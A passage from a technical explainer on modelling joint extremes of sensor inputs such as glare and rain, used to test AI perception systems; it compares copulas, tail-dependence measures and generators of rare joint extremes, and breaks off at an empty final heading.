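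A log can also mix regimes. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 records come from winter and contain every extreme of glare and rain, which are independent within the season. Each input is then extreme in 100 winter records and both are extreme in about ten, so χ(0.99) is 0.10, ten times the value for independent inputs. That figure is correct for a fleet with the same mix of seasons, but wrong for one that drives mostly in winter. Splitting the data is a simple check, but each split leaves fewer extremes to count. Splitting made no visible difference to χ or η in *An utopic adventure in the modelling of conditional univariate and multivariate extremes*. O'Toole and colleagues deal with a similar problem across locations by grouping Irish weather sites where rain and wind have similar tail dependence.

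Sensors that reach a maximum reading cause a different error. Suppose the glare sensor saturates in 300 of the 10,000 records. The 99% quantile is then the maximum reading, and the tester can't tell from the log which 100 records had the most glare. Suppose also that rain was extreme in 25 of the true top 100 and in 20 of the other 200 saturated records. Breaking the ties at random would give about 15 joint extremes and an estimate of 0.15 instead of 0.25. If all the tied readings get the highest rank, as *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* defines ranks, 355 records count as extreme in glare, rain or both, and the paper's formula gives −1.55, which is obviously wrong. Das and Fasen-Hartmann note that tail measures need marginal distributions that are continuous above some threshold, and a capped sensor's readings don't meet this condition. The tester can measure χ(u) below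 the cap, in this case up to about the 97% quantile, or use a sensor with a wider range.

Data missing at random do limited harm. *Tail dependence under sample failures* (Ferreira and Ferreira, 2020) works out the effect for readings within one series, and the same algebra applies to two sensors that fail independently. If each sensor records 90% of its readings and logs a zero for the rest, χ falls by a factor of 0.9, from 0.25 to 0.225. If an unrelated reading replaces each missing one, the factor is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and χ falls to 0.205. For positively associated inputs, η does not change in either case.

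Those results assume that failures are unrelated to the size of the reading, but a storm can knock out the sensor recording it. If 15 of the 25 joint extremes are missing for that reason, the estimate drops from 0.25 to about 0.10, and the tester can't detect the loss from the remaining records. An operator who parks the fleet in bad weather causes the same loss. The tester should log every outage with its time and compare the times with an independent source, such as a nearby weather station. The tester can also calculate χ(0.99) twice, counting all the unexplained outages as joint extremes and then none of them, to get a range that may be much wider than the confidence interval.

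## Choosing a statistical model for joint extremes

A log of 10,000 frames may contain only two or three with glare and rain both above their 99.9% quantiles. To estimate how often such combinations occur, a tester has to fit a model to the available frames and extrapolate to where there are few or none. Models with similar estimates at the 95% quantile can differ by a factor of two or more at the 99.9% quantile, largely because they make different assumptions about λ.

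### The Gaussian and t copulas

The most familiar choice is the Gaussian copula, which takes its dependence from the normal distribution. A tester draws two correlated normal values, converts each to its percentile, and then uses the measured marginals to turn the percentiles into glare and rain readings. Schmidt (2006), in *Coping with Copulas*, writes it as

C(u₁, u₂) = Φ_ρ(Φ⁻¹(u₁), Φ⁻¹(u₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a percentile into a standard normal value and Φ_ρ is the joint distribution of two standard normals with correlation ρ. Positive values of ρ cover the whole range from independence (ρ = 0) to inputs that always rise together (ρ = 1). Ten inputs need one correlation per pair, or 45 in total.

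To see why λ is 0 at any correlation below 1, suppose glare is h standard deviations above its mean. Rain then has a conditional mean of ρh and a conditional standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), so it reaches h only if it is at least h√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) conditional standard deviations above that mean. With ρ = 0.5, that is 1.3 standard deviations when glare is at its 99% quantile and 1.8 at the 99.9% quantile. This distance keeps growing with h, so the probability that rain also reaches h falls slowly to zero.

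χ(u) uses the same quantile for both inputs, so for some copulas it can miss extremes that cluster at different quantiles, such as glare at its 99.9% quantile and rain at its 95%. This does not explain why λ = 0 for the Gaussian copula, because Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) prove in *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* that the usual measures already give the highest possible values for that copula.

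The Student t copula is the copula of the t-distribution, which multiplies both normal values by one shared random factor. Its second parameter, the degrees of freedom ν, controls how variable that factor is. When glare is very high, the shared factor is probably large, so the spread of rain grows in proportion to h. The gap that rain has to close, measured in units of that spread, settles at √((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) instead of growing. This leads to the formula in *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012):

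λ = 2·t_{ν+1}(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where t_{ν+1} is the distribution function of a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, the square root is √(5 × 0.5/1.5) = 1.29. A t variable with five degrees of freedom falls below −1.29 with probability 0.127, so λ is about 0.25. At the same correlation, λ is 0.39 for ν = 2 and 0.08 for ν = 10, and as ν increases the t copula approaches the Gaussian.

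The shared factor also makes low values coincide as often as high ones, and it links extremely high values of one input to extremely low values of another. For ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, the limiting probability that rain is extremely low when glare is extremely high is 0.012. Because λ stays above zero even without correlation, a t copula for ten inputs cannot make one of them independent of the rest. *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, by Demarta and McNeil, constructs skewed and grouped versions that allow more varied dependence. The ordinary t copula suits inputs disturbed by a common cause.

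### How different they are at testable levels

Comparing λ = 0.25 with λ = 0 suggests an enormous difference. The table gives the expected number of joint extremes in a million frames. The last column uses a Gaussian copula with its correlation raised to 0.636 to match the t copula at the 95% quantile.

| Threshold for each input | Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | t, ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 | t divided by Gaussian | Gaussian, ρ = 0.636 |
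|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile | 12,200 | 16,900 | 1.4 | 16,900 |
| 99% quantile | 1,290 | 2,880 | 2.2 | 2,130 |
| 99.9% quantile | 54 | 263 | 4.8 | 115 |

At the 95% quantile, the t copula produces only 1.4 times as many joint extremes as the Gaussian with the same ρ. The ratio grows without limit as the threshold rises, but even at the 99.9% quantile it is less than five.

The last column is the more realistic comparison, because a tester who fits a Gaussian copula will choose the correlation that matches the data. In a log of 10,000 records, the t copula should produce about 29 joint extremes at the 99% quantile and the refitted Gaussian about 21. The difference is less than two standard errors, so the tester may well be unable to tell from the log which copula is right. But at the 99.9% quantile, the refitted Gaussian gives fewer than half as many joint extremes as the t copula.

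Checking only the marginal distributions can miss the difference between a Gaussian and a t copula. In *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails*, Riasat (2026) drew 100,000 samples from each copula and gave every variable a standard normal marginal. Plots of the marginals were indistinguishable, but the t copula had a substantially higher probability of both variables exceeding a threshold. The paper does not give ρ, ν or the probabilities for this example. With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, we would expect both variables to exceed their 99% quantiles in 129 of the Gaussian samples and 288 of the t samples.

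Riasat argues more broadly that people who use generative models to make synthetic data should compare covariances as well as marginals. This is sensible, but it would not catch missing tail dependence, as the paper acknowledges. In a separate test on images of clothing, a multivariate normal distribution fitted to the data had a covariance error of 0.25, compared with 4.92 for a neural network. The normal distribution has λ = 0 for every pair whatever the images contain, so a tester can't learn anything about joint extremes from its low covariance error.

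### Clayton, Gumbel and other extreme-value copulas

Some copulas have tail dependence at only one end. The Clayton and Gumbel copulas belong to the Archimedean family, which Charpentier, in *Unifying copula families and tail dependence*, defines by

C(u₁, …, u_d) = φ⁻¹(φ(u₁) + … + φ(u_d)).

The function φ, called the generator, converts each percentile to a new scale. The formula adds the converted values and converts the total back to a probability.

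The Gumbel copula uses φ(t) = (−ln t)^θ with θ at least 1. When both inputs are at the same percentile, C(u,u) = u^k, where k = 2^(1/θ). Near u = 1, u^k is approximately 1 − k(1 − u), and substituting this into the formula for χ(u) gives λ = 2 − 2^(1/θ) at the high end. At the low end, λ is 0 unless the inputs always move together. The Clayton copula uses φ(t) = t^(−θ) − 1 with θ above 0, which gives λ = 2^(−1/θ) at the low end and 0 at the high end. Flipping both inputs gives the survival Clayton copula, which has its tail dependence at the high end.

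These copulas are easy to fit to a pair of inputs when only one end of their range is dangerous. They are much less suitable for ten inputs, because the sum treats every input alike and so gives every pair the same λ. Nested versions only partly relax this restriction.

The Gumbel copula is also an extreme-value copula, the kind that arises when a tester keeps only the highest reading of each input from each long block of time. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* gives it as the limit of C(u₁^(1/m), u₂^(1/m))^m as m grows, where C is the copula of the original readings and the full expression is the copula of the maxima over m readings. When both inputs are at percentile u, an extreme-value copula equals u^k, with k between 1 and 2, and λ = 2 − k. The Hüsler–Reiss copula is also an extreme-value copula, with λ = 2 − 2Φ(a/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and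 a larger a means weaker dependence.

Extreme-value copulas are the natural choice for records of weekly or yearly maxima. In camera testing, however, the week's strongest glare may come on Monday and its heaviest rain on Thursday, so dependence between the maxima does not mean that any single frame contained both. These copulas also cannot represent a pair that has λ = 0 but is still dependent, because k = 2 means exact independence.

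The table compares five copulas, four of them with λ close to 0.25 at the high end.

| Copula | χ(0.95) | χ(0.99) | χ(0.999) | λ, high end | λ, low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| t, ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Survival Clayton, θ = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gumbel, θ = 1.24 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
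| Hüsler–Reiss, a = 2.30 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

With 100 exceedances per input, the standard error of χ(0.99) is about 0.04, so a tester could not distinguish the last four at that quantile. Their similarity has a theoretical basis. Demarta and McNeil show that the Gumbel copula closely approximates the limiting copula of maxima from a t distribution, and that the Clayton copula closely approximates the limiting copula of observations in the t distribution's joint lower tail. For a single pair, choosing among these four therefore matters much less than deciding whether λ is above zero.

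### Building a model from pairs

With more than two inputs, a vine copula lets the tester choose a different copula for each pair. Take glare (1), reflections on the lens (2) and rain (3). The joint density of their percentiles is

c(u₁, u₂, u₃) = c₁₂(u₁, u₂) × c₂₃(u₂, u₃) × c₁₃|₂(u₁|₂, u₃|₂).

The first two factors describe the dependence between glare and reflections and between reflections and rain. For the third, the tester recalculates the percentiles of glare and rain among frames with the same level of reflections, then models any remaining dependence between them. The tester can calculate these new percentiles, u₁|₂ and u₃|₂, without extra data because, as Schmidt shows, each is a derivative of the pair's copula.

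In a vine copula, glare and reflections could have a Gumbel copula while rain and reflections have a Gaussian one. The tester has many choices to make, because ten inputs need 45 pair copulas and there are about 490 trillion ways to arrange them into a vine. Most applications also assume that the copula linking glare and rain, given reflections, is the same at every level of reflections. If glare and rain are more closely linked when reflections are extreme, the model will miss that stronger link, which is what the tester is looking for.

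Glare and rain appear together only in the vine's third factor, so their tail dependence has to be derived from all three factors. Li and Wu (2011), in *Extremal Dependence of Copulas*, developed a density-based method that is especially useful for this.

These copulas describe the whole range of the inputs. If a tester fits one to an entire log, the ordinary records outnumber the extreme ones and largely determine the fit, so the tail can be wrong even when the overall fit looks good. One remedy is a censored fit, which uses the exact values of readings above a threshold and marks the others only as below it. The next three models use only the extreme records.

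### The multivariate generalised Pareto model

The generalised Pareto distribution is the standard model of how far a single input exceeds a threshold. Under this model, a reading above the threshold exceeds it by more than y with probability (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ), where σ sets the scale and γ the heaviness of the tail. Engelke and colleagues compare the distribution's role to that of the normal distribution for averages, because it approximates the tail of most common distributions.

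The multivariate version describes records in which at least one input exceeds its threshold. Li and Castro-Camilo (2025), in *On the Importance of Tail Assumptions in Climate Extreme Event Attribution*, set out how to build it:

1. Draw a random number E from an exponential distribution with mean 1. This is how far the most extreme input exceeds its threshold, on a standardised scale.
2. Draw a random pattern T, with one value per input, independently of E.
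3. Give each input the value E + T_j − max(T). The input with the largest T gets E, and the others fall short of it by their gap in T.
4. Convert each value to the input's own units, using its σ and γ.

Because E and T are independent, more extreme events have the same pattern as less extreme ones. Suppose the less extreme of two inputs is always D below the other. At least one input exceeds a level v with probability e^(−v), and both do with probability e^(−v−D). Among frames where at least one input exceeds v, the share where both do is therefore e^(−D), whatever the level. If D is 1.95 and each input is equally likely to be the larger, that share is a seventh, which corresponds to χ = 0.25.

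This makes extrapolation simple, since a tester can measure the pattern at the 95% quantile and use it unchanged at the 99.9% quantile. The model is a good choice if estimates of χ(u) have levelled off. If they are still falling, the model overestimates how often extremes occur together at higher quantiles.

### Conditioning on one extreme input

The conditional model of Heffernan and Tawn, from 2004, does not require the fraction to hold. The tester puts all inputs on a Laplace scale, on which a percentile p above the median becomes −ln(2(1 − p)). For records in which glare has a large value x, the model for rain is

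rain = a·x + x^b·Z,

where Z is a random residual with the same distribution at every large x. With a = 1 and b = 0, rain keeps pace with glare and the pair is asymptotically dependent. If a is below 1, rain falls behind and λ = 0. For a bivariate normal distribution, a = ρ² and b = 0.5.

Suppose a = 0.6 and b = 0. The 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% quantiles are 3.9, 6.2 and 8.5 on the Laplace scale. When glare is at these levels and the residual is zero, rain is at 2.3, 3.7 and 5.1, which are its 95.2%, 98.8% and 99.7% quantiles. Rain gets heavier as glare increases, but for rain to reach the same level as glare, the residual must be 1.6, 2.5 and 3.4. Residuals that large are increasingly unlikely, so χ(u) falls as u increases.

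The tester estimates a and b from records with extreme glare and keeps the residuals to simulate more extreme cases. When there are several other inputs, each has its own a and b, so rain can increase as fast as glare even if lens dirt does not. This makes the model attractive when there are many sensors.

The conditional model's main drawback is that it starts from one chosen input. If that input is glare, conditioning on rain requires a second fit, and the two fits may give different probabilities that glare and rain both exceed their 99.9% quantiles. A tester with an obvious main hazard, such as glare for a camera, can condition on that.

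### Angular-radial models

Newer models describe each record by its distance and direction from the centre of the data. Murphy-Barltrop, Richards and colleagues (2026) use one called the semi-parametric angular-radial (SPAR) model in *Exploring climate change effects on concurrent floods and concurrent droughts*. They centre the data, calculate each record's distance R and direction W, and estimate how common each direction is. For every direction w, they find the threshold u(w) that R exceeds with a small probability α. They then fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excess over that threshold, with a scale and shape that depend on w. Neural networks can estimate these functions of direction.

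In the multivariate generalised Pareto model, size and direction are independent, but in SPAR the tail can be longer in some directions than in others. For example, both inputs can be put on a scale where each has an exponential tail with mean 1. Along the diagonal, where both inputs are equally extreme, the average excess over a high threshold is then about 0.71 if the inputs are independent, 1.06 if they are normal with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.41 if they are asymptotically dependent. SPAR can fit any of these values, so the tester does not have to decide in advance whether λ is zero.

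SPAR also covers combinations of high and low values in a single model, and it does not require fitting the marginals separately. Murphy-Barltrop and colleagues applied it to simulated flows in four neighbouring rivers in the Upper Danube basin. They found that simultaneous floods and drought-like conditions both become more likely by the end of the century under a high-emission scenario, and that changes in dependence contribute strongly to these increases.

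Fifty simulated versions of each 30-year period, or about 78,000 weekly maxima per river, made it possible to check the fit unusually well. Few testers will have that much data. With 10,000 records and ten inputs, most directions would contain hardly any extreme records, and the estimates there would depend heavily on how the neural network generalizes from other directions.

### Whether to assume that λ is above zero

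The argument for assuming λ > 0 is caution. A Gaussian copula gives λ = 0 whatever the data, and a tester with few extreme records may not notice if that is wrong. Furman and colleagues see their result as another reason to replace the Gaussian copula with copulas that have stronger tail dependence.

Traditional models of joint extremes assume multivariate regular variation, which many environmental statisticians say is false for their data. Murphy-Barltrop and colleagues call the assumption untenable for environmental processes because the variables often do not reach extreme values at the same time. Ma, Zhang and Wikle (2025), in *Modeling Spatio-temporal Extremes via Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, add that limiting models are often unrealistic at the thresholds people can observe, regardless of how the variables behave at more extreme levels.

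In the earlier example, suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.5, but a tester assumes that χ stays at its 95% value of 0.24. The tester would then estimate 244 joint extremes per million frames at the 99.9% quantile instead of 54, which is about 4.5 times too high. If the inputs follow the t copula and the tester fits the Gaussian with ρ = 0.636, the estimate is 115 instead of 263, too low by a factor of 2.3.

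Someone deciding whether a car is safe might reasonably prefer to overestimate tail dependence, but this is cautious only if the system fails more than twice as often on joint extremes as on single ones. With fixed marginals, each additional frame with both extreme glare and extreme rain means two fewer frames with only one of them. At the 99% quantile, 1.95% of frames have at least one extreme if χ is 0.05, but only 1.75% do if χ is 0.25. If a model fails on half of these frames, whether they have one extreme or both, assuming the higher χ lowers the estimate of these failures from 0.975% to 0.875% of all frames.

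### Models that let dependence weaken

Li and Castro-Camilo compare the multivariate generalised Pareto model with two alternatives. The exponential factor copula model adds one shared exponential random number to a set of correlated normal values. Far enough out, the shared number dominates, so λ is always above zero:

λ = 2(1 − Φ(κ√((1 − ρ)/2))),

where κ is the rate of the exponential distribution. With ρ = 0.5 and κ = 2.3, λ is 0.25. At lower levels the normal part still matters, so χ(u) can fall a long way before it levels off.

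The Huser–Wadsworth model can reach λ = 0. It multiplies a shared factor R by values W_j that have λ = 0 among themselves:

X_j = R^δ × W_j^(1−δ).

R and each W_j have the same heavy-tailed distribution. If δ is above 0.5, the shared factor dominates and λ is positive; otherwise λ is 0. Fitting δ to the data can therefore determine whether λ is positive, but the same δ applies to every pair, so the model does not fit well when a region has strong dependence between neighbouring sites and none between distant ones, or when only some sensors in a set share a cause.

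Li and Castro-Camilo first tested the factor model and the generalised Pareto model on data simulated from the Huser–Wadsworth model, with 1,000 records per dataset. They used each model to estimate the probability that the average of two inputs exceeded a high level. When the true probability was 0.01, the typical error was 0.0003 to 0.0005 with the factor model and 0.0021 to 0.0025 with the generalised Pareto model.

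The assumption that λ > 0 can explain only a small part of the second result. The generalised Pareto model's error was 0.0025 at δ = 0.3, where λ is 0, and still 0.0022 at δ = 0.8, where λ is well above zero. Sampling noise is one possible cause, since the model's estimate starts from a count of exceedances, and counting alone would give an error of about 0.003 with 1,000 records. The factor model also assumes λ > 0, yet it did well even at δ = 0.3. Letting χ(u) fall within the observed range seems to have mattered more than getting its limit right.

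### How much the choice changed climate conclusions

The same study then used all three models to examine whether human influence has made extreme rainfall more likely. It compared two sets of climate simulations of the years 1985 to 2014 at 433 locations in Europe, one with human influence and one without. Li and Castro-Camilo took the highest rainfall of each winter week, about 390 values per location, and modelled groups of nearby locations together. For each set of simulations, they estimated the probability that a weighted sum of rainfall across a group would exceed its 5-year or 50-year level.

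Overall, human activity appeared to have reduced the risk under the generalised Pareto model but increased it under the factor model. The Huser–Wadsworth estimates had a similar spatial pattern to those from the factor model, but most were close to zero. In Italy, Germany, the UK and Ireland, among other places, the factor model showed a clear increase in risk where the Huser–Wadsworth model showed little change or a slight decrease.

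Overestimating dependence is not a safe error here, because the result is a comparison of two probabilities. If the model overstates them by different amounts, it can make the smaller one look larger. A tester who uses one of these models to compare joint extremes in two cities, or before and after a sensor upgrade, faces the same risk.

At the locations Li and Castro-Camilo checked, the generalised Pareto model's χ(u) was nearly constant and mostly too high, while the Huser–Wadsworth and factor models followed the data more closely. This is a good reason to distrust the generalised Pareto model's conclusions, but it does not show which of the other two models to believe. Those two also fitted χ(u) better in a second application, to 251 locations in the United States, but their results again disagreed. The Huser–Wadsworth model estimated marked decreases in risk in the Northeast and Midwest,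 while the factor model gave mostly small or uncertain effects. Li and Castro-Camilo prefer the factor model, partly because it agrees with an earlier study.

Some of the disagreement may come from causes other than the tails. The Huser–Wadsworth model fitted the marginal distributions poorly, and in the United States it significantly underestimated the observed rainfall. The method also chooses the weights in the sum to maximise the measured effect of human influence, so the combination of locations analysed may have differed between models.

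The Huser–Wadsworth model's flexibility was also hard to use in practice. At one European location, a wide range of values of δ fitted the marginal data almost equally well, and the best fit was 0.99995, almost at the edge of the allowed range. A tester with a few hundred independent records can expect similar trouble. It is then safer to fit one model with λ above zero and one with λ = 0, check both against the measured χ(u), and calculate the failure rate under each. If the system is acceptable under only one model, the tester needs more extreme records, or a bound on the failure rate that does not depend on choosing a copula.

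## Generating joint extremes rarer than any in the data

A fitted copula can estimate the probability that glare and rain both exceed their 99.9% quantiles, but testing also requires actual cases. A log of 1,000 frames may well contain none, and resampling can't add new ones because it only repeats frames already in the log. Over the past few years, statisticians have built generators that learn from moderately extreme records and produce rarer ones. They have tested these generators on finance and climate problems, often with simulated data, but not on the inputs of an AI system.

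### Separating size from direction

Most of these generators rely on a property of heavy tails. An input has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a large value x falls like x^(−s), where s is the tail index. Doubling the threshold then divides the probability by 2^s, however high the threshold is. When several inputs are jointly heavy-tailed, the size of an extreme record becomes nearly independent of its direction, meaning the relative proportions of the inputs, at high thresholds. The mixes of glare, rain and dirt in the worst storms are then distributed in nearly the same way as in moderately bad ones.

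A tester can therefore learn directions from the top few per cent of records, where there are enough data, and draw sizes from a Pareto distribution, which has exactly this power-law tail. Suppose the tester rescales every reading to 1/(1 − percentile), as in the classifiers trained on extreme cases. A frame with glare at its 97.5% quantile and rain at its 96.7% quantile becomes (40, 30). Its size is the sum, 70, and its direction is (4/7, 3/7). If the generator combines that direction with a size of 3,500, the new frame is (2000, 1500), with glare at its 99.95% quantile and rain at its 99.93% quantile. On this scale s is 1, so a size above 3,500 is one fiftieth as likely as a size above 70.

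The tester still has to convert the new frame to physical units. A log of 1,000 frames has no reading that corresponds to the 99.95% quantile of glare, so the tester needs a model of each marginal distribution that extends beyond the largest observation. Engelke and colleagues describe a general procedure of putting the inputs on a standard scale, extrapolating there, and converting the results back.

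### SSGEN as an algorithm

Gupta and Deo (2026), in *Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence*, present an algorithm called SSGEN (Self-Similar Generative Estimation). They designed it for financial stress tests, which examine what happens when several institutions suffer large losses at once. It has five steps:

1. Calculate the size of each record, and keep the k records whose size exceeds a threshold t.
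2. Divide each of these records by its size, and train a generative model on the resulting directions.
3. Estimate the tail index s from the sizes of the same k records.
4. Draw a direction from the trained model. Independently, draw a size from the Pareto distribution in which the probability of exceeding r is (t/r)^s.
5. Multiply the two to get a new extreme record.

Step 2 can use any type of model that learns directions accurately enough, such as a kernel method, a normalising flow or a diffusion model. To get a full distribution, the tester combines the generated records with the original records below t, giving the generated ones a weight of k/n, where n is the size of the log. To get only joint extremes, the tester keeps just the generated records in which every chosen input exceeds its threshold.

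SSGEN works in the original units and uses one tail index for all the inputs. If rain had a heavier tail than glare, more extreme records would more often be extreme in rain alone. Rescaling the inputs first avoids this and fixes s at 1, but part of the extrapolation then depends on the marginal models.

### When the generated probabilities are correct

Gupta and Deo also ask what a generator must get right for its joint extremes to occur with the right frequency. Their answer uses the limiting tail measure, ν*. For a set B of input combinations that excludes the area around zero, and apart from awkward cases at its boundary,

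t^s × P(inputs / t lie in B) → ν*(B) as t grows.

The probability on the left shrinks as t grows, and the factor t^s cancels the shrinkage. If B is the set in which glare and rain are both at least 1 on the rescaled axes, where s = 1, then ν*(B) is the tail dependence coefficient λ. The measure also gives the corresponding number for every group of three or more inputs, for unequal thresholds, and for weighted sums of inputs.

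Gupta and Deo prove that a generator with the correct ν* gives the correct probability to first order for every joint-stress event in a broad class, meaning that the ratio of the generated probability to the true one approaches 1 as the event becomes rarer. The generated mix of inputs within the event also approaches the true mix. A generator with the wrong ν* gives the wrong probability for at least one event in the class, though the tester may not care about that event.

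The result has two main assumptions. First, the joint density f of the d inputs follows a power law in every direction, so that t^(s+d) × f(tz) approaches a positive, continuous function of z as t grows. Multivariate t distributions satisfy this. Second, when all the inputs are scaled up together, the quantity defining the event grows in proportion to them. A weighted sum of losses minus a fixed amount of capital qualifies, because the capital becomes negligible. The smaller of two inputs also qualifies, and it exceeds a threshold exactly when both inputs do.

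Matching the marginals is therefore not enough, even if every pair matches too. Gupta and Deo give an example of two insurance networks with identical marginal tails and identical pairwise probabilities of distress, but markedly different probabilities that every institution is in distress at once.

The assumption about density is the more restrictive one for a tester. If the limiting density is positive in every direction, it is positive where glare and rain are both large, so λ is above zero for every pair of inputs. Inputs joined by a Gaussian copula violate this assumption even when each has a heavy tail, so SSGEN would overestimate how often their extremes coincide.

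### How many records to learn from

A high threshold t leaves few records from which to learn directions. A low threshold brings in records whose directions are not yet typical of the far tail. Gupta and Deo describe this trade-off with a bound on the largest difference, over all possible events, between the generated and true probabilities under stress. If SSGEN learns from k = n^(1−q) of n records, the bound is proportional to

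n^(−(1−q)a) + n^(−qv/s).

The first term is statistical error, and a, which is at most 1/2, describes how quickly the estimates improve as the number of extreme records grows. The second term is bias, and v describes how quickly the true density approaches its limit. A larger v means a faster approach. The table uses n = 10,000, a = 1/2 and v = s. Because the bound has unknown constants, only the relative sizes of the table's values matter.

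| Extreme records used | Statistical term | Bias term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,585 | 0.025 | 0.158 | 0.184 |
| 464 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.093 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |

If the density approaches its limit more slowly, with v = s/4, the two terms balance at only about 22 records and their sum is 0.43. In practice the tester doesn't know v, so they cannot use the formula to pick a threshold.

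More inputs make directions harder to learn. With a = 1/2 and v = s, halving the bound takes eight times as much data. For ten inputs and a moderately smooth density of directions, a standard rate that Gupta and Deo cite gives a = 2/13, so halving the bound takes about 180 times as much data. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and real directions may be simpler, but it is a reason for caution about learning the joint tail of ten sensors from a few hundred extreme records.

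An error in the tail index also has a larger effect the further the extrapolation goes. With 100 extreme records and s = 2.5, the standard error of s is about 0.25. An error of that size changes the estimated probability of a record ten times the threshold size by a factor of 10^0.25, or about 1.8.

### SSGEN on simulated insurance losses

The main experiment simulates ten risk factors and 20 institutions. One institution is exposed equally to all ten factors, and each of the others is exposed to two. Gupta and Deo drew 1,000 training samples of 1,000 records and trained SSGEN on the 100 largest records in each, using a diffusion model for the directions. They compared it with a fitted t copula and with using only the stressed records already in the sample.

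One measure was the loss that each institution stays below in 90% of stressed cases. Each sample's error was the largest relative error among the 20 institutions. When all 20 were under stress, an event with a probability of 0.005, the median error was about 15% for SSGEN, 25% for the few observed records alone and 47% for the t copula, a badly chosen model.

The result supports SSGEN, but the test was favourable to it in three ways. First, an event with a probability of 0.005 occurs five times, on average, in 1,000 records, so the data usually contained a few stressed cases. Second, the data came from a distribution that satisfies SSGEN's assumptions, and Gupta and Deo deliberately gave it a structure that a t copula cannot reproduce. Third, the directions settled very quickly. The simulation mixes the limiting directions with a second set that fades as size increases, and by the 90% threshold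 the second set accounts for only about one extreme record in 200, so it introduces almost no bias.

SSGEN can also search for the most likely way a given joint extreme could arise, such as the most likely combination of glare, rain and dirt that puts all three beyond their limits. Gupta and Deo tested this with five risk factors by comparing the estimated combination with the true one. For an event with a probability of 0.02, the mean squared error was 0.059 for SSGEN and 0.193 for the t copula. At a probability of 0.01, the errors were 0.066 and 0.095, so SSGEN's advantage was smaller for the rarer event.

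### Stretching records with large deviations

*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) uses a different principle that does not need heavy-tailed marginals. Large-deviations theory studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink on an exponential scale. It shows that when a rare event happens, it usually happens in close to the most likely way. Suppose two independent inputs have standard normal distributions and their sum must exceed 6. The density at (3, 3) is about 8,100 times the density at (6, 0), so nearly all the cases beyond 6 lie near (3, 3).

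Deo's generator moves existing records outwards while keeping these likely combinations the same. It multiplies each input z_j, which must not be negative, by

c^(κ_j), where κ_j = log(1 + z_j) / log(1 + largest input in the record).

The stretch factor c is greater than 1. With c = 2, the record (9, 2) becomes (18, 2.8), so the larger input doubles and the smaller one grows by a factor of 1.4. The stretch is uneven to allow for inputs with different tails. An input with a lighter tail will usually be smaller in an extreme record and should grow more slowly. After stretching every record, the generator keeps those whose total loss exceeds the target.

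Deo chooses the smallest stretch factor c that leaves about 50 records beyond the target. According to the theory, for the marginals in the main experiment, a factor of 2 turns a 1-in-1,000 event into roughly a 1-in-20 event. A factor of about 2 is therefore enough with 1,000 records, since about 50 of them would fall beyond the target. With only 250 records, the factor would need to be about 3.4.

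The experiments used samples of 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 simulated records, with 1,000 repetitions at each sample size. The main experiment had a network of 30 insurers and ten risk factors. The risk factors had a t copula and Weibull marginals, which have lighter tails than a power law. Deo compared the generator with a Gaussian copula that had exactly the right marginals. The target was the 99.9% quantile of the total loss. About 100 of 100,000 draws from a correct model would exceed that level, but none of the draws from the Gaussian copula did.

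Even allowing for chance, a count of zero means that the Gaussian copula made these losses at least 30 times too rare. The gap was only about fivefold in the earlier comparison of joint extremes for one pair, but a much larger gap is plausible for ten inputs because the shared factor in a t copula can push many of them up at once. The size of the gap also depends on the t copula's correlation and degrees of freedom, which the description of the experiment omits.

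The stretched records closely matched the true distribution of stressed losses, the fraction of institutions in distress, and how concentrated the losses were. In a second experiment at the 99% quantile, with 20 risk factors and 30 banks linked in three ways, the generator was more accurate than the Gaussian copula and the observed records.

The 99.9% test goes beyond the data in most training samples, unlike the SSGEN result, which had about five stressed cases per sample. A sample of 250 records has a 78% chance of containing no loss above that level. But the theoretical guarantee is weaker than SSGEN's. It ensures that the generated cases cluster around the right combinations but sets no fixed limit on the error in their relative frequencies. Deo does not claim to estimate rare-event probabilities without bias. A tester could use the stretched records to look for failures, but should not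 read a failure rate directly from them.

### Why ordinary neural generators miss joint extremes

A neural generator turns random noise into artificial data. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network learns to distinguish the artificial data from real data, and the generator learns to produce data that the second network misclassifies as real. Engelke and colleagues review several reasons such generators work poorly in the tail.

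The input noise is one limit on the tails a GAN can produce. The usual networks can stretch their input only by a limited factor, so a GAN fed with uniform noise produces bounded data, and one fed with normal noise produces data with light tails. If rainfall has a heavy tail, neither can reproduce it.

The training objective also depends mostly on ordinary cases, a problem that classifiers share. If joint extremes make up 0.25% of frames, a training batch of 128 frames has a 73% chance of containing none. Leaving them out therefore increases the generator's training loss very little.

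The directions of the extremes can also be wrong. Engelke and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that generators built from ReLU networks, a common type, produce extremes in only a finite number of directions. These networks are piecewise linear, so when one noise variable is much larger than the rest, the output moves along a fixed line. Real storms can have any mix of glare and rain, but the extremes from such a generator would have only a limited number of fixed mixes.

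According to the same review, AI weather models generalise less well than physical models to record-breaking events. The AI models make forecasts, so this is only indirect evidence about generators.

### Neural generators designed for extremes

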